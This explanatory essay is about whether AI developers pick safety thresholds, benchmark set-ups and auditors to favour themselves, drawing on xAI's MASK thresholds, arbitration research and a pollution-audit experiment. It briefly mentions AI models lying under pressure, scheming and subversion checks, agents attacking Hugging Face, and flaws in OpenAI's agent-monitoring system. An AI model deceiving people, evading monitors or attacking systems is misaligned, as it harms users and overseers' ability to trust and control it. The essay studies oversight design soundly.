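# How third parties can verify that AI developers' commitments were not chosen to favour one side

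## What it means for a commitment to be selected against the other side

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a developer (a company that trains frontier AI models) about what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most large developers have made at least one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a policy of this kind. But developers still decide what the policy says, as Gallagher points out for The Midas Project, a watchdog group, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Developers also negotiate terms with outside evaluators, including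 for the embedded evaluations of 2026, and may later negotiate with each other over the pace of development.

Suppose a developer promises to stop work on a model if it scores above 45 on a test of dangerous capability. The developer chose the test, the threshold and the evaluator who will run the test. Even if the developer intends to keep its word, the public cannot tell what the promise is worth, because it does not know what else the developer could have offered, such as a threshold of 35 or a different test on which the same model scores 60.

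The *proposer* is the side that drafts a commitment, here the developer. The *counterparty* is the side that must decide whether to rely on it, which may be a rival, a government or the public. The *menu* is the set of commitments the proposer could have offered. *Adversarial selection* means choosing from the menu the option that favours the chooser while presenting it as neutral. The claim of neutrality matters because a developer that openly offers the weakest terms it will accept is bargaining, and the counterparty can respond accordingly. A *third party* is anyone else who might vouch for the choice, such as an auditor or an evaluator.

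### Selecting, breaking and misreporting

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has supplied a real case close to the imagined one. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) left its thresholds for malicious use to a later version. For one virology test the threshold column held only "X%", with 15% as an example, next to a score of 35.4% for the best language models of the day. By August xAI (2025) had a fuller *Risk Management Framework*, with a threshold for dishonesty. It would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public benchmark that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. Grok 4, xAI's leading model at the time, had a rate of 0.43 by xAI's own measurement.

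xAI also wrote that it compares its benchmarks with others it "could potentially utilize". So there was a menu, but xAI did not publish the other candidates or Grok's results on them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it settled on MASK and one half because these were sensible or because Grok 4 already passed.

A later xAI release raised a question of breach rather than selection. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, a new coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released it anyway, on the ground that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the criterion was unconditional. Given the wording, xAI's excuse looks weak. Gallagher classes the episode as ignoring the rules, and adds that a model which acts on its own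 in a codebase arguably poses more risk of losing control, not less. Outsiders could argue about a breach because xAI had published both the threshold and the score, which let them compare its conduct with its text. That comparison can't detect selection, because selection happens before the text exists and a developer can fully honour a selected commitment.

Adversarial selection also differs from lying about results. A developer that measured 0.72 and reported 0.40 would be committing fraud, and an honest re-run of the test would expose it. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, since it published the unfavourable figure. A re-run would not expose adversarial selection, because every published number can be true.

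Economists use a similar phrase, *adverse selection*, for a different problem. In the textbook case, an insurer offers one policy at one price. People who know they are likely to fall ill buy it more eagerly than healthy people do, so the insurer ends up with a costlier pool than it priced for. The better-informed side in that case decides whether to accept a contract the insurer wrote, whereas a developer making a commitment is the better-informed side and writes the terms itself. This can still lead to adverse selection. If counterparties cannot tell selected terms from neutral ones, they will discount all promises alike. A developer willing to bind itself tightly will then get little credit for it, which gives that developer its own reason to want proof.

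### What a proposer can select

A proposer can select the terms, the evidence or the third party.

The terms are the text of the promise: the threshold, the models it covers, the exceptions and what follows when a model crosses the threshold. Counterparties rarely see the options a proposer turned down, but Gallagher describes a case in which two versions are public. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It defined tiers of risk but attached no binding mitigations to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Readers can compare the two and see which one Anthropic gave legal force. The comparison alone cannot show whether this was adversarial selection, because that depends on how Anthropic presented the thinner document and why it wrote it.

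Vague wording lets the party proposing a commitment wait to choose its meaning until it knows how each reading would affect it. OpenAI's policy called for safeguards against misalignment once a model reached "High" capability in cybersecurity. When GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level in February 2026, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the safeguards only for models that also showed long-range autonomy. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

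The evidence is whatever shows that a model falls on one side of the line. Two people can run "the same test" with different question sets, graders, prompts or versions of the model. xAI's later use of MASK is an example. In December 2025, xAI (2025) kept the threshold of one half in an updated framework. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that Grok 4.1 had scored just under that threshold, at 0.49 in its reasoning mode and 0.46 without. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a rate of 0.27 on "a modified version of the MASK dataset". xAI printed the old figure of 0.43 for Grok 4 alongside, but did not explain the modification or state whether it had tested Grok 4 again on the modified set.

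The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June includes neither MASK nor a numerical limit on dishonesty. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", a regraded version, and treats the figure as a release indicator, not a pass-or-fail test. The apparent fall from 43% to under 1% combines changes in the models with changes in the test, and the published figures are not enough to separate them.

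Choosing a third party includes deciding what it may examine and publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes current assessments as governed by bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence timing, scope and publication. It recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to audit for deception and scheming, but the model's card includes neither the evaluators' names nor their findings.

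### How much a free choice of set-up is worth

Choosing the evidence can give a developer a large advantage even if every option is reasonable. As an illustration, suppose the developer with the threshold of 45 has 20 defensible ways to set up its test (for example, four prompt formats combined with five limits on the number of attempts), and the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4. A typical set-up puts the model above the threshold, so the developer has to stop.

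Suppose the developer instead runs all 20 set-ups and reports the lowest score. The lowest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected lowest score is 50 − 1.87 × 4, or about 42.5. The model now passes, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The table gives the same calculation for smaller menus, along with the chance that at least one set-up scores below 45.

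| Set-ups tried | Expected distance below the mean (standard deviations) | Expected lowest score | Chance that at least one is below 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 43.8 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 42.5 | 89% |

The first few set-ups account for most of the fall in the expected lowest score. Five bring it almost to the threshold, and going from 10 to 20 lowers it by little more than a point. The calculation assumes that the developer sees the scores before it chooses. If it has to choose without seeing them, the expected score is 50 however many set-ups there are.

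Correlation between set-ups shrinks the effect. Twenty variants of one test share most of their questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the expected extremes of equally correlated variables from those of independent ones. For positive correlations the reasoning is short. Split each score into a part that all the set-ups share and a part peculiar to one. Choosing among set-ups can exploit only the peculiar part, and its standard deviation is 4 × √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two set-ups. With ρ at 0.5, the expected lowest of 20 is 44.7, still a pass. With ρ at 0.75 it is 46.3, and the developer would usually have to stop. (This applies if the 4 describes how uncertain any single score is beforehand. If it is the spread measured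 across the 20 finished results, the shared part has already dropped out and 42.5 stands.)

The same arithmetic applies to public leaderboards, where the developer picks among models and wants the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audited Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and found that some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would be expected to be about two standard deviations above their average by chance.

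The researchers measured the effect directly by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well within the margins of error of around 20 points on each score, so luck alone put four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. I put more weight on these live results than on the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, where the gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

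The audit also has limits as evidence of selection. The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so they documented that Meta could select among them but not that it did. They also ran their own entries through Cohere, which competes with the companies in question.

### Neutral procedure and balanced outcome

A third party can vouch for a commitment in two ways. It can certify the procedure, meaning that the proposer could not steer the choice, for instance because both sides fixed the test before anyone had results or drew it at random from a list they had both accepted. Or it can certify the outcome, meaning that the term, however it was chosen, does not favour one side compared with the other available options.

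A neutral procedure doesn't guarantee a balanced outcome, or the reverse, as the 20 set-ups show. If an auditor draws one at random, the procedure is neutral, yet about one draw in ten gives a score below 45 and lets the model through. If the developer instead runs all 20 in private and reports one that scores 50, the outcome is balanced, but the developer could just as easily have reported one that scores 42.5. A counterparty that has to rely on the developer again next year would want to know that. Even a random draw favours the developer if the developer wrote the list of 20 itself and left out the set-ups on which its model scores high.

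Certifying an outcome requires a standard of balance, and the two sides may well disagree about which to use. One possible standard is the middle of the menu of options, but where that falls depends on who drew up the menu. Balance also doesn't show whether the commitment protects anyone. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* dismisses xAI's thresholds as near-meaningless because meeting them provides little evidence of safety, and that criticism would stand even if xAI had chosen the figure of one half at random. Certifying a procedure avoids the dispute over standards but requires either access to the developer's records or a role for the auditor from the start. Brundage and colleagues favour giving auditors such a role, letting them define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating those a company has preselected.

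A developer may have an honest reason for a one-sided term. xAI regraded MASK so that a model obviously playing a role no longer counts as lying. The reason is fair, since a model that plays a villain on request is not deceiving anybody, but the change also lowers xAI's measured rate of lying. A developer may keep an evaluator away from some systems because the details are legitimately confidential, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many are. Pressure can also bias a judgement without anyone planning to deceive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

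An auditor is therefore unlikely to prove a motive and does not need to. It can instead look for evidence of which alternatives the proposer considered, which results it had seen before choosing, and what reasons it recorded at the time. For xAI's threshold, that would mean the list of benchmarks xAI compared with MASK and Grok 4's scores on each as of August 2025. For the regrading, Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate under the original MASK grading would be very informative.

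## Choosing and paying the third party

An auditor can ask which benchmarks a developer considered and what scores it had already seen, but this is of little use if the developer hired that auditor for being easy to satisfy. A developer can gain influence over the auditor by drawing up the list of candidates, picking one, paying the fee, setting the length of the appointment or deciding whether to end it early. Someone also has to check the auditor's work. The best evidence on these decisions comes from outside AI, from studies of arbitration and a field experiment on pollution audits in India.

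### Drawing up the list and picking from it

Suppose a developer and a government must agree on one of five evaluators, ranging from A, the most lenient, to E, the strictest. The developer prefers A and the government prefers E. Under a rule called *shortlisting*, one side names three of the five and the other side picks one of the three. If the developer writes the shortlist, it names A, B and C, because it knows the government will pick the strictest of the three, which is C. If the government writes the shortlist, it names C, D and E, and the developer picks C, so the middle candidate is chosen whichever side writes the list.

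This works only if the shortlist is long enough for the number of candidates. If the developer shortlists three out of 101, it names its three favourites and the government takes the strictest of them, which is the developer's third favourite. When preferences are directly opposed, the side that writes a shortlist of *k* names gets its *k*-th choice. To reach the middle of *n* candidates, where *n* is odd, the shortlist needs (*n* + 1)/2 names, or 51 out of 101. Even that fails if the developer also writes the long list. It can fill a long list of five with its five favourites from a market of 101. The rule then gives a shortlist of three, and the two sides still end up with the developer's third favourite.

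In *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight proposed the rule and proved that each side can secure a candidate at or above its own median choice, whatever the two sides' preferences. Only (*n* − 1)/2 candidates rank below the picker's median, so a shortlist with one more name than that must include someone at or above it. The side that writes the shortlist can get the same result by listing its own top (*n* + 1)/2 candidates. They also showed that no other two-stage procedure in which each side sees the other's moves gives both sides this guarantee without sometimes passing over a candidate both would have preferred.

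Whoever writes the shortlist still has an advantage when the two sides partly agree. Suppose both consider D and E incompetent and C mediocre, while the developer slightly prefers A to B and the government slightly prefers B to A. The developer can then shortlist A, D and E, which leaves the government no sensible choice but A. The government gets its second choice, while the developer gets its first. Tossing a coin to decide who writes the shortlist would at least give both sides the same chance of that advantage.

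Arbitration agencies commonly use a different rule, *veto-rank*. Without seeing the other's choices, each side strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. The surviving candidate with the best combined rank wins. Honest answers lead to good results, but each side is tempted to guess whom the other will strike, because striking the same person wastes a strike.

De Clippel and colleagues tested the two rules on separate groups of students, 158 in all, who chose among five options worth between nothing and $1 to them. When preferences were directly opposed, pairs missed the middle option 27% of the time under veto-rank and 18% under shortlisting. Practice removed that gap. Among students who met this case late in their session, the rates were 11% and 13%. In one case where preferences partly overlapped, practice did not help veto-rank. Late in the session, 24% of its outcomes left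 at least one side below its median choice, compared with 6% under shortlisting. Choosing an evaluator is probably more like the overlapping case, since both sides want one that is competent and quick. But an experiment with students playing for up to a dollar is weak evidence about governments and AI companies, and the proof is a better reason to use shortlisting.

When the US Justice Department settles a criminal case with a company, over bribery for example, it may require an outside monitor to check that the company reforms. Under a 2018 Criminal Division policy, the company proposes three candidates and says which it prefers. The department can accept one or reject all three and ask for more names. The company pays the monitor. It can pick its candidates from a large market of lawyers and consultants, so it would ordinarily get someone close to its first choice. The protection therefore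 comes mostly from the department's right to reject all three candidates. The settlement also fixes the monitor's term, which stops the company from dismissing a monitor who finds too many problems.

### When one side knows the candidates better

The proof for shortlisting assumes that both sides know the candidates. That is reasonable for unions and employers, who meet the same arbitrators year after year. But when a developer has worked with many of the evaluators in the field, a government office is much less likely to know them as well as the developer does, and the public is even less likely to.

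Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, used about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their brokers from 1998 to 2019 to study what happens when one side is better informed than the other. Brokers' contracts send such disputes to arbitration, where FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, draws a list of arbitrators at random and each side strikes a limited number of names. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has verified the draw. Industry-friendly arbitrators were still 50% more likely to end up on a case than consumer-friendly ones from the same kind of list. If both sides had been equally well informed, each would have struck the arbitrators who favoured the other, and an arbitrator would have gained nothing by leaning either way.

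An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 in the median case. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators to decide which ones to strike. Their advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the investor had a specialist lawyer, which suggests that it came from better information. In a subset of cases where the researchers could see the whole random list, the firms were better than investors at striking arbitrators unfavourable to them.

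Letting the parties strike arbitrators from the list also affects how arbitrators decide cases. Arbitrators earn a fee only if the parties leave them on the list, so if only the firms know who is lenient, arbitrators can stay on it by not annoying firms. Each arbitrator then has a reason to be slightly friendlier to firms than the others are, and the whole pool shifts towards the industry. Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by $60,000. They attribute about 60% of that increase to removing the firms' advantage in striking and 40% to reversing the shift in the pool. An investor with an excellent lawyer can counter the firms' striking but not the shift, because there are no neutral arbitrators left to choose.

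The $60,000 comes from a calibrated model, so it is less reliable than the 50%, which the researchers measured. Comparing arbitrators with each other cannot reveal a bias they all share, so the estimate of its size depends on the model's assumptions about what arbitrators would consider fair if they weren't under pressure to get work. Still, evaluators who compete for developers' business face the same incentive. In the model, two obvious remedies backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay lowers the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators have more reason to please firms when the job is worth more. Letting both sides strike more candidates also hurts investors who don't know whom to strike.

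When both sides are well informed, competition for work instead keeps arbitrators near the middle, because each side removes those known to favour the other. Two rival developers choosing a joint auditor would be closer to this case, so shortlisting might serve them well. If the other side is the public, it seems safer to appoint the auditor at random, with neither side able to remove candidates.

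### Who pays, and who checks the checker

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when a company no longer controls who audits it or how much the auditor is paid. Their two-year experiment was run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. The plants hired and paid the auditors, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

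To measure how wrong the reports were, the researchers sent engineering colleges to repeat the readings at the same spots in unannounced visits called *backchecks*. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the backchecks, 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

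The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system that differed in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of each auditor's readings. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
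- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges doing the backchecks were certified to audit only a different class of plant, so they would never compete for work with the auditors they checked.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution for the plants that had not hired them, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, as auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band below the particle limit, compared with 14% in backchecks.

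Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also raise that group's average, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The evidence that reporting became more honest is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that pollution fell.

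The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Accuracy pay may have had an effect of its own, because the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when that pay started in the second year. But this is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without backchecks, a plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor. Auditors with a reputation for leniency still win business if plants can choose them, even when there are backchecks. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason to invent the readings. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with those from arbitration, where higher pay made matters worse. The Gujarat fee was nearly double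 the market rate, but an auditor could not earn it by pleasing a plant.

Two features of Gujarat made the reform easier than it would be in AI. First, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet within days. No comparable measurement can check an evaluator's judgement that a model is not scheming, and the nearest equivalent is re-running a fixed benchmark on the same model. Second, the regulator punished offenders. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Without that threat, accurate reports would have mattered less to the plants.

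### How long the appointment lasts and who can end it

Limiting how long an auditor can work for one client is a common way to keep the two from becoming too close. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant. Their teams also needed recertification every two years, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Auditors still misreported 29% of readings. Duflo and colleagues explain that rotation alone might fail because a reputation for leniency also helps an auditor win work from other plants. Auditors who rotate therefore still depend on clients in general. AI evaluators could be more dependent, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each would quickly hear about a strict report on another.

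A fixed term protects an auditor only if the client can't end it early or offer the prospect of renewal. The evidence fairly clearly supports a set period, no renewal at the developer's discretion, and dismissal only by whoever made the appointment, for reasons stated in advance. The US monitor's terms come close to this, although the company still pays the monitor. In AI, the developer can also end the relationship by cutting off access to its models.

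### How developers appoint evaluators today

Developers generally choose their own evaluators and often fund them. Outside evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described a lopsided relationship with developers and no common standards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Evaluators usually get short notice before a release, which is one sign of this imbalance. If an evaluator refuses poor terms, the developer can usually find another evaluator.

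In September 2026, Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for it. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will also work for other developers.

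Accenture has a separate partnership with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's products. NPR found that the two companies did not mention this as a possible conflict of interest in their press releases. Nothing suggests that the partnership has affected Accenture's findings, but Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and it overlooked signs of the fraud that brought Enron down. Several evaluators would help if they examined the same systems and could contradict each other, but Anthropic could still reward leniency if it divides the work among them and decides whom to keep.

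METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their models. That policy would also cover its review of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But METR acknowledged that free use and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project behind the report had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Refusing fees removes only one source of pressure, and METR deserves credit for listing the others.

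Even a government evaluator depends on developers for access. ITPro reported that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first time it had left the institute out. The institute is publicly funded and does not need Anthropic's business, but it had no power to require access.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. Each large developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The paper estimates this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the criteria for assessors, and choose and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and could report interference through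 a protected channel.

The plan would apply two parts of the Gujarat reform to AI, outside appointment and pay from a common pool, but it has no direct counterpart to the random backchecks or the pay for accuracy. The fund's independence would also depend on who appoints the people running it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large developers, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. That may be the quickest way to start, but if contributions stay voluntary, a developer that dislikes the fund's assessors can threaten to leave.

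Government pressure has so far produced less independence than this. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promises: internal controls on its models, an internal team to test those controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The accord is voluntary and does not define "independent". Under it, the government neither approves the auditor nor keeps a list of qualified ones.

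CNA (2026) reported that the companies and the administration met again on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. It will also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its management chose the auditor a month before the committee first met, and before the standards that the auditor will presumably check existed. A careful board would have the committee appoint the auditor, which the timetable allows. But outsiders would need to know who chose the auditor, and from which candidates, before giving much weight to the word "independent".

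| Arrangement | Who draws up the list | Who picks | Who pays | Can the audited company drop the third party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Regulator certifies auditors | Plant | Plant | Yes |
| Gujarat, new system | Regulator certifies auditors | Random draw | Central pool | No |
| US corporate monitor | Company names three | Justice Department | Company | Not on its own |
| Pooled AI fund (proposed) | Fund sets criteria | Fund | Fund, from developers' contributions | No |
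| White House Accord | Nobody | Developer | Developer | Nothing in the accord prevents it |

### Who would appoint the auditor in law

Legislators have mostly focused on who may act as an auditor. The main federal proposal is a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, license "independent verification organizations" to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. A verifier that found a serious problem would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court.

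Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the draft with two developers' proposals. Anthropic wants qualified evaluators, licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI would have each developer retain its own auditor, with CAISI setting the audit method but not the safety standard. Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest at separating the builder from the tester. This ranking is unsurprising from a nonprofit that has spent two years promoting licensed verifiers, but the evidence from Gujarat supports it on this point. Practice lags far behind Anthropic's proposal. Three months later, no pooled fund existed to make the appointment, and Anthropic chose Accenture itself.

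Licensing determines which verifiers are eligible, but not who chooses among them. Fathom describes its model as a competitive marketplace of licensed verifiers, which suggests that developers would choose their own. That could bias verifiers towards developers, even with licensing. Arbitrators who compete to be chosen by the better-informed side come to favour it, and certifying auditors did not prevent a similar bias in Gujarat. A licensing office could counter this by re-testing a sample of each verifier's work and withdrawing licences from lenient verifiers, but it would need the staff and access to do so. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk.

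States have proposed similar arrangements. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to provide voluntary certification of AI models. The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol in a state register, but would not have made the state choose each company's auditor. Virginia ordered a study in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of independent verification the next month. A register makes it easier to look up an auditor's record, which could reduce the developer's advantage in knowing the candidates, but it doesn't change how the auditor is paid.

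The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Licensing auditors could make this problem worse by giving the state's approval to an auditor the developer picked for leniency.

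### The developers' case for choosing

Developers have serious reasons to want to choose their own evaluators. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies before. A strict ban on past connections would exclude many of the best evaluators. Random selection could also assign a software specialist to judge a biological risk.

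Security is a stronger reason for developers to want a say in who runs the tests. An evaluator may see unreleased models and trade secrets, and a careless evaluator can cause harm directly, for which the developer may have to answer. ITPro has traced incidents involving AI systems from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by Irregular, a testing firm. Speed matters too, since a new model loses commercial value while it waits for an auditor.

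These reasons justify giving developers a say in who qualifies as an evaluator, which is a much smaller power than choosing one. In Gujarat, the regulator certified auditors for technical competence before the researchers chose among them at random. AI developers could similarly help write the security and expertise requirements for each type of test, and an outside body could choose from whoever met them. A developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, for example that it also works for a rival, and the appointing body could rule on the objection. Appointing evaluators for a fixed period, before a given model is ready, would remove most of the delay. The Irregular case is also weak support for the developers' argument, since they had presumably chosen the firm themselves.

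The argument from expertise is hardest to answer when very few evaluators qualify. If only three can test for biological risk, choosing one at random does little to reduce the developer's influence, because all three may want its future business, and if only one qualifies, there is no choice to make. The useful safeguards in such a field are paying the evaluator from a common fund, appointing it for a term that the developer cannot cut short, and having a second team repeat some of the work.

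## Setting the scope, access and publication terms of an evaluation

An independent evaluator can write a report that is true in every sentence but still misleading if its contract keeps it from examining the problem. The contract sets what question the evaluator asks, which models and training runs it examines, whom it interviews, whether it reads internal messages and how long it has access. It also sets what the developer may cut from the public report (the developer's *redaction right*) and whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts. A developer usually knows where its weak points are, so it can use any of these terms to keep them out of the report.

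Early contracts gave evaluators few rights. METR has asked people not to describe its first work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Terms had improved by spring 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR thanked them for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had involved. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it again worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

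### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve the full text of reports.

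Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has three tiers for outside evaluators. Those in the first investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier, which includes METR, adds access like an employee's.

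OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which it linked to its promises under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the work is divided among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI had already run a smaller pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the pilot's terms.

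| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood (July–August) | OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents | One researcher from each; internal code, documents and some technical staff; escorted, on OpenAI's devices | Broad summary of a 61-page private report; OpenAI may redact, and the evaluators may not disclose the redactions on their own |
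| Anthropic with METR (October, third tier) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with systems comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No prior approval; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| Anthropic's second tier | Depends on the engagement | More information than in the first tier | As in the third tier |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio and others) | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve |
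| OpenAI with Apollo (November) | Four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; selected models, records and employees | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |
| OpenAI with METR (November) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Report to follow |
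| OpenAI with Transluce (November) | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Report to follow |
| OpenAI with Goodfire (November) | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

### The question and the models it covers

In *OpenAI's Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing (2025)*, the company described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluation of this kind starts from a list of claims, and a developer can tilt the list by leaving out those it expects to fail. Apollo's agreement has four, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

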